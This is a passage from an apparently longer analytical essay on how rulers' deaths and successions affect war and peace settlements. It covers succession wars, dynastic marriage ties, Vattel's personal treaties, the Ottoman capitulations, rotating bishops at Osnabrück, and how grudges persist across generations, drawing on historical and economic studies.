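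The result for autocratic heirs matters most for the claim that leader deaths stabilize settlements, because a dead dictator's coalition usually picks the next ruler. Natural death in an autocracy therefore tends to produce the kind of successor whom rivals have most reason to test.

A new leader who wants to make peace also faces political risk at home. Michael Colaresi found in *When Doves Cry* (2004) that leaders who make concessions to a rival and get nothing back tend to lose office. A conciliatory successor therefore has reason to wait for the rival to concede something first, but a rival who wants to test the new leader is unlikely to do so.

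Colaresi's finding also weakens the case for waiting, because the conciliatory successor may not last. The invented example assumed permanent peace with him. Suppose instead that another aggressive leader eventually replaces him and the cycle repeats. With *h* at 10%, the loss from waiting is about 36 if conciliatory leaders last ten years on average, compared with 21 if they last forever. If they last only five years, the loss is about 43, which is again more than the loss from war.

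### Fights over the throne

Uncertainty about what a new ruler will do can lead to war, and so can uncertainty about who the ruler will be, which was common in the monarchies of medieval and early modern Europe. The Hundred Years' War grew out of a dispute over whether a claim to the French throne could pass through a woman. The wars of the Spanish, Polish and Austrian successions, which began in 1701, 1733 and 1740, are named after the thrones at stake.

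Successions substantially increased the risk of civil war in Europe, according to a summary by Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell that Opalo quotes in *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe*. Kokkonen and Sundell combined a record of civil wars with the fates of monarchs in 28 European states over 800 years. A list of famous wars would not have been enough to show the effect, because it leaves out kings whose deaths were not followed by war. They focused on rulers who died naturally. Rebels depose a king when the country is already in trouble, but illness and old age kill kings whether or not it is, so a rise in civil war after natural deaths is probably an effect of the succession.

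Wars of succession declined drastically when hereditary monarchies replaced elective ones. *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death*, a related study by Kokkonen and Sundell of 27 monarchies between 1000 and 1800, linked primogeniture, under which the eldest son inherits the throne, to fewer civil wars at successions, fewer coups and longer reigns. These comparisons are less secure than the one based on natural deaths, because kings did not adopt primogeniture at random, and stable dynasties may have found it easier to introduce.

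Primogeniture seems to work partly because it gives the heir a reason to wait. A ruler needs an heir so that his supporters know the regime will outlast him, but an heir is also a rival with a reason to hasten the succession. Elizabeth I of England refused to name one because she feared her subjects would turn to the next ruler before she died. OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022) explains that an eldest son is a generation younger than the king and can wait his turn, whereas the king's younger brother may not live long enough. France's Capetian kings passed the crown from father to son for about 300 years, until the direct male line died out in 1328.

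A weakness of primogeniture was that the heir could be a child. When King John of England died in 1216, his heir, Henry III, was nine. The regent, William Marshal, had to fight a civil war against rebel barons and a French prince who wanted the throne, and the regency made political concessions, including reissuing Magna Carta.

The case is complicated, however, because the barons had rebelled against John himself and the French prince had landed in England before John died. John's death left the crown to his son, who was still a child, but it also removed the man the rebels hated. Many of them went over to the son, and the war ended within a year.

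Modern successions are usually safer, but they happen much more often, so the total risk can be higher. *The Changing of the Guard*, by Cornell, Knutsen and colleagues, covers a thousand years of European successions and two centuries of successions worldwide. It found that the overall risk of a civil war over the succession was higher in some fairly democratic systems than in some autocratic ones, mainly because democracies change leaders more often. Suppose a monarchy has a 10% risk of civil war at each succession and one succession every 20 years, while a republic has a 3% risk and an election every four years. The monarchy's risk averages 0.5% a year and the republic's 0.75%.

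### What a new ruler's weakness means abroad

A disputed succession can draw in other states, as it did in 1216 and 1740. In 1740 the Austrian ruler, Charles VI, died and left his lands to his daughter, Maria Theresa. Two months later Frederick II of Prussia, who had been king for less than seven months, invaded the Austrian province of Silesia.

Even an undisputed successor may have little freedom of action at first. *Leadership Turnover, Domestic Constraints, and International Conflict*, which appeared online in June 2026, develops this idea with evidence from ancient China. Its theory emphasizes the domestic constraints that new leaders initially face, however strong they are in absolute terms. These constraints could raise or lower the risk of war. A ruler who must first secure his court may avoid foreign adventures, but his neighbours may see an opportunity, and he may himself want a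 war that lets him promote his own men. In the turnover trap, other states don't know the new leader's resolve at first but learn about it over time. In this theory, the leader's actual position changes as he gains control, so even a rival who knew everything about him would have a reason to act early or to wait.

Successions may also disrupt how rivals learn about each other. *Mapping Diplomatic Representation in Europe, 1648-1715* (2026) examines 63 changes of ruler between 1651 and 1712. A state's diplomatic missions were about 10.5 percentage points more likely to end around a change of ruler than in its ordinary years, with a margin of error of roughly 5 points either way. Excluding successions in the first or last year of a major war did not change the figure, so the wars do not explain it. A new king may end a mission without any quarrel, simply because he wants his own man in the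 post. But an experienced ambassador who leaves takes his contacts and his knowledge of the court with him, just when other states most need to know what the new ruler intends.

### Deaths that cut family ties

Some royal deaths endangered peace even though the ruler stayed the same. European dynasties often married their children to each other to end a war or prevent one. The humanist Erasmus doubted in 1516 that such marriages could bring lasting peace, because "as soon as one of the pair dies, the bond of accord is broken".

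Benzell and Cooke (2018), in *A Network of Thrones*, tested his remark on the Christian monarchies of Europe from 1495 to 1918. They built a family network in which each link joins a parent and child, two siblings or a married couple. They measured the closeness of two rulers as 1 divided by the number of links on the shortest path between them. Two rulers whose children have married each other are three links apart, so their closeness is 1/3. Rulers with no living connection have a closeness of 0.

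A simple comparison shows no consistent relationship between closeness and war. Marriages may have had no effect, or dynasties may have arranged them with the rivals they were most likely to fight, which would hide any benefit. To distinguish these explanations, Benzell and Cooke looked at what happened when someone on the shortest path between two rulers died. They found 274 such people and excluded 12 whose deaths might have had political causes, including seven who were assassinated and a duke hit by a cannonball. Most of the others whose cause of death is known died of old age, illness or childbirth.

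A typical death of this kind reduced closeness by 0.06, roughly the difference between a path of four links and one of five. It raised the chance that the two countries were at war in a given year by 1.65 percentage points, give or take 0.8, compared with an average of 4%. The yearly chance of a new war starting rose by 0.29 points from a base of 0.9%, and the chance of an existing war continuing into another year rose by 4.1 points from a base of 81.4%.

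For two rulers connected only by their children's marriage, the estimate implies that losing that connection would raise the yearly chance of war by 9.2 percentage points. The American Economic Association's *Family ties* (2021) reports that the published version of the study puts the increase at 9.5 points. The added danger lasted about eight years, roughly as long as the families took to rebuild most of their former closeness.

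The increase in war after the death of a relative who connected two rulers seems to come from the loss of the connection, not from a succession or from turmoil at court. The increase remained when deaths that vacated a throne were left out, and the deaths of close relatives in general were not followed by more war. A relative at a foreign court could pass messages, spy or serve as a hostage, but Benzell and Cooke could not determine which of these mattered most.

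The evidence has two weak points. War was already somewhat more common just before these deaths, which Benzell and Cooke think may be because a dying go-between can no longer mediate. There are also fewer independent events than observations, since the 632 yearly observations of countries at war within five years after such a death trace back to only 66 people.

Benzell and Cooke also estimate that the spread of family ties explains 48% of the long decline in European war. This is a much bolder claim, because they assume that gaining a family connection reduces conflict as much as losing one increases it, and they acknowledge that their method measures only the effect of losing one. By the 1910s more than 95% of pairs of monarchs had a living family connection, yet most of Europe went to war in 1914. Kaiser Wilhelm II complained that his grandmother, Queen Victoria, who had died in 1901,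 would never have allowed it.

Whatever its exact size, the effect complicates the argument that death helps settlements by removing people with grudges, because death also removes people whose relationships keep the peace.

### When turnover calms and when it inflames

Whether an expected succession restrains a rival depends mainly on who he thinks will come next. Suppose that in the waiting example, besides the yearly chance *h* of a leader with whom peace is free, there is a yearly chance *k* of a hawk whom the state would have to fight at a cost of 60 instead of 40. Waiting a year is then worthwhile only if 38*h* is greater than 1 + 19*k*. If the two kinds of successor are equally likely, each must have a yearly chance of more than about 5.3%, double the earlier threshold. If the hawk is twice as likely as the other leader, waiting is never worthwhile, however close the present ruler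 is to death.

Schub's argument and Wolford's model of attacks on doves are therefore compatible. A state waits when its rival's current leader is about as bad as any it can expect to face, and it may attack when he is better than his successor will be. Even then, it gains little by attacking unless the war can be decisive enough to bind the successor.

After a succession, the risk of war is lowest when the rules make clear who rules and other states already know roughly what the new leader will do. A democratic successor from the same party best meets both conditions. Primogeniture made clear who the next king would be, which prevented many civil wars, but not how he would act. A neighbour could still be unsure of his resolve, or sure enough of his hostility to attack before he was crowned.

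Schub's study comes closest to measuring the net effect of turnover on peacetime rivals. A state that has changed leaders twice in ten years has had more untested leaders than one that has kept the same ruler, so his estimate should include some of the harm from the turnover trap as well as the benefit of waiting. It still links turnover to a lower risk of conflict where peace is expensive. But most of that turnover was political and could bring a different coalition to power, whereas the rivals of an ageing dictator may be waiting only for an heir with much the same aims and a new need to prove himself.

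## Promises and punishments that end with a person

Rulers once made many promises that bound them personally and were meant to expire with them. Emer de Vattel, a Swiss jurist whose *The Law of Nations* (1758) became a standard handbook for diplomats, called these "personal treaties". He distinguished them from "real treaties", which bind the state and last as long as it does or until a date the parties have set.

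### Vattel's tests

Vattel gives rules for telling real treaties from personal ones in Book II, chapter XII. A treaty made by a republic is always real, because the people who negotiate it act only for the state. A treaty is also real if it has a fixed term, if the parties declare it perpetual, or if a king makes it "for himself and his successors". Naming the king in the text does not make a treaty personal, since the name may only record who made the agreement. A treaty to defend a king and his family is personal by nature.

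If these rules don't settle the matter, Vattel looks at who benefits. He presumes that a treaty is real if it helps both sides about equally, because each king would want his country to keep the advantage. If it burdens one side much more than the other, he presumes that it is personal, because no king would willingly accept such a burden for his kingdom forever.

Vattel's example of a personal treaty is a defensive alliance between two kings for the length of their lives. One of them is attacked, receives help from his ally, and dies before he can return it. His successor owes the ally gratitude but doesn't have to send troops. Vattel doesn't think the ally has been cheated, since the ally gambled on who would need help first.

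Vattel explains why rulers might want promises that end with the person who made them. Circumstances change, a burden that is light today may become unbearable, and a ruler's successor may see things differently. This is close to the argument that lapsing promises make the commitment problem easier to manage.

But Vattel also says that a peace treaty is perpetual by nature, and that once a king has validly handed over a province, his successor cannot undo the transfer. A ruler's death therefore ended alliances and personal favours much more often than it ended peace settlements. Even for alliances, he thought disputes over duration had become rare, because sovereigns now usually stated the duration in the treaty.

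New rulers still commonly confirmed the real treaties they inherited. Vattel advised them to, because people respect their own promises more than inherited ones. The crisis data of Goemans and colleagues fit this remark, since an earlier settlement made a clear difference only while the leader who made it was still in power.

### Renewal under each new sultan

The Ottoman Empire regulated its trade with European states through charters that Europeans called capitulations. A charter let a country's merchants travel, worship and trade in the empire under the protection of their own consuls. Çiftçi (2022) explains in *Mediation as a Diplomatic Tool in Ottoman Capitulations* that a charter was formally a one-sided promise by the sultan. He could withdraw it if he thought the other side was no longer a friend, and each new sultan had to renew it.

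*The French Capitulation (‘ahdname) of 1604* (Dipratu, 2024) traces what France gained from these renewals. Selim II's charter of 1569 had 18 articles. Murad III added three in 1581, and Mehmed III added eleven in 1597. Ahmed I, who had recently come to the throne, added ten in 1604, amended eight and dropped one, which left 41.

Some changes removed terms that no longer suited the parties. The 1581 charter required English merchants to sail under the French flag, and the 1597 charter dropped that requirement. The article that Ahmed dropped was about freeing captives in Anatolia and the Balkans. By then North African corsairs held most of the French captives, and Dipratu thinks the French ambassador preferred to rely on another article with no geographical limit.

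Renewal also gave the sultan a chance to show displeasure. Murad III was reluctant to renew the French privileges in 1575, after France had begun to move closer to Spain, and in 1580 he gave England a charter despite French opposition. Talbot (2016), in *A Treaty of Narratives*, notes that gifts given to obtain or renew a charter generally went only from Europeans to Ottoman officials, and included fabrics, clocks and jewellery.

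An accession was a good occasion to revise the terms, but in practice the timing of charters was only loosely tied to accessions. Murad III had reigned for more than six years before he granted France its charter, and Mehmed IV for about 25 before he issued a greatly expanded one in 1673. Ahmed I granted new clauses in 1607, three years after his first charter, without any change of ruler. Many of the articles that were new in the 1604 charter recorded orders and customs that already existed.

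The terms did follow the balance of power. When the empire was strong, its sultans used the charters to reward allies against the Habsburgs. After 1683 they needed European mediators to make peace with their enemies, and they granted new privileges in return. Çiftçi argues that Europeans then came to regard the privileges as rights.

In 1740, after French mediation had helped the Ottomans to a favourable peace with Austria, Mahmud I granted France a charter that also bound his successors, which made the promise real in Vattel's sense. Later sultans therefore lost a routine occasion to ask for better terms. In 1914 the Ottoman government unilaterally abolished the capitulations, over the protests of the European powers. The case supports the idea that promises limited to one reign can be adjusted without a rupture. But France was more often the sultan's partner than his rival, so the case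 is weaker evidence about settlements between enemies.

### Taking turns at Osnabrück

Catholics and Lutherans were enemies in the prince-bishopric of Osnabrück, a small German state ruled by its bishop, and each side held it for part of the Thirty Years' War. Under the Peace of Westphalia, which ended the war in 1648, they took turns ruling it. Each bishop ruled for life, and the Lutheran bishops came from the House of Brunswick-Lüneburg.

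| Bishop | Church | Rule after the peace | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franz Wilhelm von Wartenberg | Catholic | 1648–1661 | 13 |
| Ernest Augustus of Hanover | Lutheran | 1662–1698 | 36 |
| Charles Joseph of Lorraine | Catholic | 1698–1715 | 17 |
| Ernest Augustus, Duke of York | Lutheran | 1715–1728 | 13 |
| Clemens August of Bavaria | Catholic | 1728–1761 | 33 |
| Frederick, Duke of York | Lutheran | 1764–1802 | 38 |

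The first five reigns ended with the bishop's death, the only limit the arrangement set. The sixth ended when the German states abolished the bishopric. The two sides had no guarantee of equal time, and the Lutherans ruled for 87 years in all and the Catholics for 63, with a gap of about three years in the 1760s.

A simple model shows how much the side out of office depended on the other side's bishop dying. Suppose that ruling Osnabrück is worth 1 a year, that being out of office is worth nothing, and that both sides have a discount factor of 0.95. Ruling forever is then worth 20. Let *h* be the chance that the bishop dies in a given year, *W* the value of the bargain to the side in office and *L* its value to the other side. Then

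*W* = 1 + 0.95[(1 − *h*)*W* + *hL*]

*L* = 0.95[(1 − *h*)*L* + *hW*].

The six reigns averaged 25 years, which corresponds to an *h* of about 4%. At that rate, the bargain is worth 14 to the side in office and 6 to the side waiting. Its value to the waiting side would fall to 2.8 if bishops reigned for a hundred years on average, to 0.4 if they reigned for a thousand, and to zero if the bishop never died.

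Now suppose the waiting side could fight for an even chance of ruling forever, which is worth 10 before subtracting its losses from the war. With ordinary bishops, it would keep the bargain as long as those losses were more than 4, but with an immortal bishop they would have to be more than 10. The side whose bishop has just died faces the same calculation, because it now has to wait.

Mortality made the turns possible, but other things also helped make them tolerable. The stakes were lower than in the model, because the peace restored the religious arrangements of 1624 and the Archbishop of Cologne kept his authority over the bishopric's Catholics. A change of ruler therefore did not threaten everyone's religion. The empire's larger princes had also agreed to the bargain and could object if somebody broke it.

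Rule for life also gave each side a reason to choose someone young. Frederick, the second son of George III of Britain, was six months old when he became bishop. He lived until 1827, so the Catholics would have waited 63 years for their next turn if the bishopric had survived. The cardinals who shortened papal reigns by electing old men had the opposite incentive, because each might hope to vote in the next election or win it.

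### A clean record for the successor

A ruler's death can also end a punishment. In the usual theory of cooperation between states, a country that cheats loses the other side's trust, and its next ruler inherits the consequences. In *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments*, McGillivray and Smith ask what happens if states punish the leader who cheated and resume cooperation as soon as that leader is gone.

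Their model starts from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two states would both gain by cooperating, but each does better by cheating whatever the other does. In their example, each state gets 3 a year if both cooperate and 2 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Under the harshest punishment, the grim trigger, one act of cheating ends cooperation forever. A state that cheats gains 1 this year and loses 1 in every later year, so the threat deters cheating only if the state's discount factor is at least 0.5.

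Punishing the leader changes what he stands to lose. Suppose holding office is worth *B* a year to him and his citizens will remove him if he cheats, to restore cooperation. He then gains 1 by cheating and loses *B* in every later year, so the threat deters him if his discount factor is at least 1/(1 + *B*). If office is worth 4 to him, this is only 0.2. Two states with a discount factor of 0.4 could not cooperate under the ordinary grim trigger, but could if each punished the other's leader.

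The citizens must also gain more from restoring cooperation than they lose by removing the leader. With a discount factor of 0.4, that gain is about 0.67, so their loss must be smaller than that. An election may meet this condition, but a revolution usually doesn't. When citizens would lose too much by removing a leader, relations may stay bad until he dies.

McGillivray and Smith give the example of Jordan. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Gulf states cut economic ties with Jordan because King Hussein had failed to enforce sanctions on Iraq. Within two weeks of his death on 7 February 1999, the Gulf states were offering money and trade to his son Abdullah, although little suggested that Jordan's policy would change. They may also have feared that a new king would lose control of the country without help. That fear would have led to the same offers, but it also depends on the change of king.

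McGillivray and Smith (2004) tested the theory more widely in *The Impact of Leadership Turnover on Trading Relations Between States*, using trade figures for pairs of countries. They found that trade stays fairly steady when a democracy changes its leader and falls when an autocracy does. But if trade had already dropped well below its historical level, a new leader in an autocracy tended to restore it. This effect was much weaker in democracies.

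The two results for autocracies fit together if relations, good or bad, depend partly on who rules. A new ruler has to earn for himself any trust his predecessor had, but he also escapes the blame for any bad relations he inherits. Other explanations are possible, since a coup can disrupt ports and banks without any decision by foreign governments, and trade that has fallen unusually low often recovers anyway. But such a recovery should also occur in democracies, so it doesn't easily explain why the effect is stronger in autocracies. *Punishing the Prince*, by McGillivray and Smith, extends the theory to government debt, sanctions and bargaining in crises.

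Trade is an easy test for a claim about rivals, because both sides profit when it resumes. The theory also implies that a dying autocrat has less reason to keep his word than a young ruler does, because he has little time left in office to lose and knows that the punishment of his country will end with him. This happens just when his rivals may be holding back because they expect him to die.

### The English claim to France

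Edward III of England took the title of King of France in 1340, and his successors used it, with a few interruptions, until 1801. About twenty monarchs inherited the claim, which suggests that claims do not fade simply because rulers die.

Several English monarchs stopped pursuing their claim to the French throne, sometimes for money, but kept the title. In 1475 Edward IV landed in France with an army and went home in return for 75,000 crowns and a yearly pension, still calling himself King of France. England lost Calais, its last possession there, in 1558. Later monarchs still used the title while making treaties with the real kings of France. James II kept it in exile, while living near Paris at Louis XIV's expense.

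George III dropped the title of King of France on 1 January 1801, when the union of Great Britain and Ireland took effect and required a new royal style anyway. France had been a republic since 1792, and its negotiators had asked Britain to drop the title at peace talks in Lille in 1797. Britain didn't do so then, probably because giving it up on demand would have looked like a concession. Britain lost no land or money by dropping it in 1801, though the king's officials needed new seals and coins, and a coat of arms without the French lilies.

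No succession took place in 1801, when George III dropped the title of King of France after using it for forty years. Turnover may have helped much earlier, by bringing in monarchs who had never fought for the French crown and didn't want to. But England had also lost the means to win it, and that alone could explain why they stopped trying. The claim was harmless long before George III renounced it, and monarchs kept it for so long because doing so caused them no trouble.

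### Dates in place of deaths

Rivals could set an end date for an agreement instead of relying on a death to reopen it. In 1606 the Habsburgs and the Ottomans ended a long war with a peace whose Latin text, quoted by Talbot, set its length at twenty years. It remained in force after Sultan Ahmed I died in 1617. The two sides renewed it several times and did not fight another major war until 1663.

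Rivals who know when an agreement will end can also prepare for war by that date. Spain and the Dutch Republic agreed to a twelve-year truce in 1609 and went back to war when it expired in April 1621. Philip III of Spain had died nine days earlier, but neither the change of king nor the end of the truce led to a new settlement.

In a letter to James Madison in September 1789, Thomas Jefferson argued that the earth belongs to the living, so one generation has no right to bind the next. He used the French naturalist Buffon's table of deaths by age to work out how long a generation's authority lasts. He calculated that half of the people aged 21 or over at any moment would be dead within 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this to 19 years and concluded that every constitution, law and public debt should expire after that time.

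Jefferson expected the objection that people can always repeal a law they dislike. He replied that repeal is much harder than letting a law expire, because factions and private interests can block a repeal, while a law with an expiry date lapses unless its supporters win a majority. His calculation would give no expiry date for a population that nobody ever left, because half of its members would never be dead.

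Madison answered in February 1790 that some debts pay for things that benefit later generations, such as a war of independence. He also expected that whenever property laws were about to expire, those who wanted to revive them would struggle violently with those who wanted new ones. This second objection applies especially to a settlement between rivals, because its expiry reopens the quarrel it was meant to end.

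Modern states set end dates for many of their agreements, though they don't use Jefferson's 19 years. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos studied a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series for *The Continent of International Law* (2016), covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. Roughly half have a fixed term, and well over half let a party withdraw after giving notice.

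Koremenos argues that states limit how long an agreement lasts because they are uncertain who will gain from it. A state may accept conditions for ten years that it would not accept permanently, because it can renegotiate once it has seen how they work. One of her main cases is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted the treaty to be permanent. Countries such as Italy and West Germany worried about what it would do to their civilian nuclear industries, so the negotiators set an initial period of 25 years. In 1995 the members extended it indefinitely. The treaty also allows a country to leave on three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

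These provisions set an explicit end, as a ruler's death once did for a personal treaty, and the parties can choose the interval. In the Osnabrück model, the bargain would be worth 8.7 to the side that has just begun to wait if the switch came every five years, compared with 6 if that side had to wait for a bishop to die. A fixed term can therefore be a better bargain than an ordinary lifetime, and it doesn't depend on anyone aging.

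A fixed term, however, requires a living ruler to hand over power. When Clemens August died in 1761, the Catholics had no bishop who could refuse to leave. If his term had run out instead, he would still have had his soldiers, officials and other territories, and the Lutherans would have needed some way to make him go.

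## How grudges fade, or persist, from one generation to the next

Rivals can't set an end date for a grudge as they can for a treaty, so if turnover makes settlements last, resentment has to weaken in some other way. The usual suggestion is that the people who suffered the injury die and their grandchildren care less. The sociologist Karl Mannheim described a general form of this idea in his essay *The Problem of Generations* (1928), where he asked readers to imagine a society in which one generation lived forever and no other replaced it.

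### Mannheim's immortal society

Mannheim listed five features of real societies that the imaginary one would lack. New people keep arriving, and the old ones keep leaving. Each generation lives through only a limited stretch of history, and each has to pass on what it has learned. The change from one generation to the next is also continuous.

People born into a society matter because they meet its customs and quarrels for the first time. Mannheim called this first encounter "fresh contact". Emigrants have a similar experience, but they bring their old habits. Mannheim thought that immortal people could do without newcomers only if their minds were elastic enough to start afresh at any time.

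Departures allow a society to forget. Mannheim distinguished memories people acquire through their own experience from those they take over from others, and he thought only the first kind had real binding power. On this view, a soldier's hatred of the enemy who shot at him should be stronger than the hatred his grandson learns from hearing about it. Mannheim concluded that "a human race living on for ever would have to learn to forget".

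He also observed that successive generations fight different opponents. An enemy who shaped all of the parents' thinking may not exist for their children. In the immortal society, everyone's first impressions would date from the beginning of human history, and people would interpret all later events through those impressions.

Mannheim's argument implies that a new generation will see an old quarrel differently, but the new view could be more hostile than the old one. He rejected the common assumption that the young are progressive, and pointed out that the old German liberals of his day were often more progressive than the student associations.

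### Forgiving, dying and losing the record

A population can become less hostile to an old enemy in three ways. Individuals can forgive. The people who hold the grudge can die while others who never held it grow up, which is called cohort replacement. Or knowledge of the injury can be lost, because nobody writes it down or because people stop reading and talking about it.

Only cohort replacement requires people to die. People can forgive an enemy and live for decades afterwards, and an archive can burn while every witness is alive. Deaths contribute to the loss of the record when witnesses have left no account, but a society can prevent that by writing down what they remember.

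An invented example shows how researchers can separate cohort replacement from changes of mind. Suppose a war generation makes up 75% of a country's adults, and 80% of that generation is hostile to the former enemy. Of the younger 25%, 40% are hostile, so overall hostility is 70%. Thirty years later, the war generation is only 25% of adults. If nobody had changed their mind, hostility would have fallen to 50%. If a new survey instead finds 40%, because hostility also dropped by 10 points within each group, then 20 points of the decline came from cohort replacement and 10 from changes of mind. Without any deaths or births, hostility would still have been 60%.

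This calculation needs at least two surveys, because a single survey can show only that the young and the old differ. In 2015, Pew Research Center asked Americans whether Japan had apologized enough for its actions in the Second World War. Among younger Americans, 73% thought that it had or that no apology was necessary, compared with 50% of older ones. The young may keep this view for life, in which case American opinion will soften further as the old die. But they may become less forgiving as they age, leaving the average unchanged.

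In the same survey, 56% of Americans and 14% of Japanese said the atomic bombings had been justified. Very few respondents had been adults in 1945, so most had learned about the bombings from others. The deaths of most of the wartime generation over seventy years had not brought the two countries' views together.

Age affects which events people consider important. In *Collective Memories of Germans and Japanese About the Past Half-century*, Schuman, Akiyama and Knäuper asked people in West Germany and Yokohama in 1991 to name important events of the previous fifty years. Both samples included many people who had lived through the war and others born long after it. For outside events such as the war, the relation between year of birth and what people named was similar in the two countries. But whether people name a war as important is not a reliable measure of whether they resent the enemy.

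### How quickly people stop paying attention

In *The Universal Decay of Collective Memory and Attention* (2019), Cristian Candia and colleagues measured how public attention declines, using citations of physics papers and patents and current online attention to songs, films and athletes of different ages. Attention fell quickly at first and then much more slowly. They attribute the fast decline to the loss of communicative memory, which is sustained by conversation, and the slow one to cultural memory, which is sustained by written and recorded material.

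In their model, communicative memory shrinks at a yearly rate of *p* + *r*, where *r* is the rate at which conversation produces lasting records. Cultural memory shrinks at a lower rate, *q*. If attention starts at 1, then after *t* years it is

*S*(*t*) = [(*p* − *q*)e^(−(*p* + *r*)*t*) + *r*e^(−*qt*)] / (*p* + *r* − *q*).

With invented rates of 0.25 for *p*, 0.05 for *r* and 0.01 for *q*, attention drops to about 20% of its original level in ten years, but takes another forty years to reach 10%. In the real data, records replaced conversation as the main source of attention after about 5.6 years for songs and 20 to 30 years for athletes.

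Most people who stop talking about a song within six years are still alive, so this fast decline does not depend on people dying. Grudges may not fade the same way, because many parents teach their children about a massacre, while few teach them to care about an old hit. Part of the decline comes from competition, since new songs and papers keep appearing and each old one gets a smaller share of attention. In the model, attention can only fall, whereas old injuries sometimes become important again.

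### German towns across six centuries

When the Black Death reached Germany in 1348, a rumour spread that Jews had caused it by poisoning wells. Many towns murdered their Jewish inhabitants, while others nearby did not. Voigtländer and Voth, in *Persecution Perpetuated*, studied 325 towns that had Jewish communities both then and in the 1920s to see whether the medieval killings predicted modern violence.

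Of the 232 towns with a medieval pogrom and usable records for the 1920s, 19 (about 8%) had another pogrom in that decade. Of the 88 towns without a medieval pogrom, one had a pogrom in the 1920s. One case is too few to give a precise ratio between the two rates, but other measures differ in the same direction. In 1928, the Nazi Party won an average of 4.0% of the vote in towns with a medieval pogrom and 2.7% in towns without one. Among towns that had a synagogue in 1938, attackers damaged or destroyed synagogues in 94% of the first group and 79% of the second. The differences remained when Voigtländer and Voth compared towns with their neighbours, typically about 20 miles away.

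Some twenty generations had died in the meantime. Jewish communities had largely disappeared from Germany by 1550 and did not return in larger numbers until the seventeenth century, so many towns seem to have handed down a hatred of people who no longer lived there. The story about the wells was false, so the townspeople had not suffered an injury. That makes the case different from a quarrel between two rivals, but it suggests that hostility can outlive everyone involved without any real grievance.

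A medieval pogrom raised a town's risk of violence in the 1920s, but 213 of the 232 towns that had one saw no pogrom in that decade. The link between medieval pogroms and votes for the Nazis had disappeared by 1933, when the party was drawing support everywhere.

Voigtländer and Voth found essentially no connection between the medieval killings and modern hostility in the cities of the Hanseatic League, a network of northern trading towns. The connection was also weaker in southern cities that were open to trade and in cities that had grown quickly since 1750. The fast-growing cities grew because outsiders moved in. Elsewhere, migration was very low before 1820, and newcomers made up perhaps 2% of a Prussian town's population in each generation.

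The argument that grudges fade as people die has a serious limitation, because the effect seems to depend on who replaces them. In most towns, the dead were replaced by children of the same families. Hostility seems to have faded where many of the replacements came from elsewhere. Similarly, a successor from a different coalition is more likely to abandon a dead ruler's quarrels than one from the same coalition.

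### Massacres and German cars

German troops occupying Greece in the Second World War destroyed hundreds of towns and villages in reprisal for partisan attacks. At Kalavryta in December 1943 they killed 693 people. By the early 2000s the two countries had been friendly for decades. After the Greek debt crisis began in late 2009, the German government demanded harsh spending cuts in return for a rescue, and demonstrators in Athens carried pictures of Angela Merkel in a Nazi uniform. A Greek bar owner told a British newspaper that "five years ago, no one had any problems with Germany."

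*Collective Remembrance and Private Choice* (Fouka and Voth, 2022) tested whether the old massacres affected what Greeks bought during the crisis. Fouka and Voth identified 400 towns that had suffered reprisals and collected monthly car registrations for 51 prefectures, or regions, from 2008 to 2014. Cars are a good test because they are expensive and German ones are easy to recognize. They measured tension between the two governments by the share of articles about it in a leading Greek newspaper.

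German brands had about 26% of the market before the crisis. When tension peaked, their share fell by 4 percentage points more in a prefecture with average exposure to the massacres than in one with none, and by 17 points more in the most exposed prefecture. The result held when Fouka and Voth controlled for local economic conditions and excluded luxury models, which suggests that it wasn't just due to poorer regions buying fewer expensive cars. Reprisals by Italian and Bulgarian troops had no such effect on German car sales.

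The timing of a change in attitudes helps show whether a new generation has replaced an old one or living people have changed. Jefferson calculated that half of a country's adults die in about 19 years, and today it takes much longer. In the Greek prefectures that had suffered German massacres, sales of German cars fell in months when newspapers covered disputes with Germany, and the fall did not last once a dispute had died down. The population avoiding German cars in 2012 was nearly the same one that had bought them in 2008. Towns with and without massacres had also voted alike before the debt crisis, but afterwards parties critical of Germany gained up to 3 percentage points more in the towns that had suffered reprisals.

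A survey in 2007 might therefore have found no sign of the grudge, but it was dormant, and a new conflict with the same country revived it. If the desire for revenge returns whenever the two sides quarrel, the range of acceptable deals shrinks, as it did in Fearon's $100 example, just when they need to agree on a new settlement.

Official recognition made the effect stronger. Since the 1990s the Greek state has awarded some of the affected places the title of martyr town, which brings no money. The committee that decides on applications seems to have favored towns where more than half the buildings were destroyed. Towns just above that line were much more likely to receive the title than towns just below it, though no more likely to apply. Luck therefore partly determined which towns the state recognized, and sales of German cars fell further in prefectures where more towns had the title.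 Sales figures don't exist for each town, so Fouka and Voth could not directly compare sales in towns just above and just below the line, which would have been stronger evidence.

The martyr town title seems to work mainly by encouraging public commemoration. Effects were similar in towns with a memorial but no title, while places that had suffered reprisals but had neither a title nor a memorial showed no change in how they voted. The researchers also surveyed 928 people in 2017. In martyr towns, residents without local roots blamed Germany for the crisis about as much as those born there to local parents, and both groups were less likely than people elsewhere to want a German car. The memory therefore affected what residents without local roots wanted to buy even though they had not inherited it from their families, whereas Mannheim thought second-hand memories had little binding power.

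### Disputes that harden with age

Disputes over land can get worse with time. In *The Path to Intractability*, the political scientist Ron Hassner argues that they become entrenched because people come to see the territory as a single whole, perceive its boundaries more clearly, and find it harder to accept anything else in its place.

Over time, changes in how people see a disputed territory can rule out ways of making a deal. Negotiators can divide a stretch of borderland between two states, or one state can give it up in exchange for money or a port. A generation later, children on both sides may have learned its outline from school maps, and settlers may have built towns in it. Dividing it then looks like mutilation, and compensation like an insult. Fearon doubted that many prizes are indivisible by nature, but on Hassner's account, people can come to see a divisible prize as indivisible.

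Hassner thinks nobody can predict when a dispute will be resolved, but he argues that observers can tell early on which disputes will become hard to resolve. They can judge this from how people see the territory at the outset and from the physical obstacles to expanding and settling there. For example, a mountain range that keeps settlers out may also keep the dispute manageable.

Old disputes may differ from young ones partly because governments settle the easy ones quickly. Those that last fifty years would therefore be unusually hard to settle even if no dispute became harder with time. But this selection effect cannot explain why a particular territory becomes more important to the people who claim it.

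### What keeps a grudge alive

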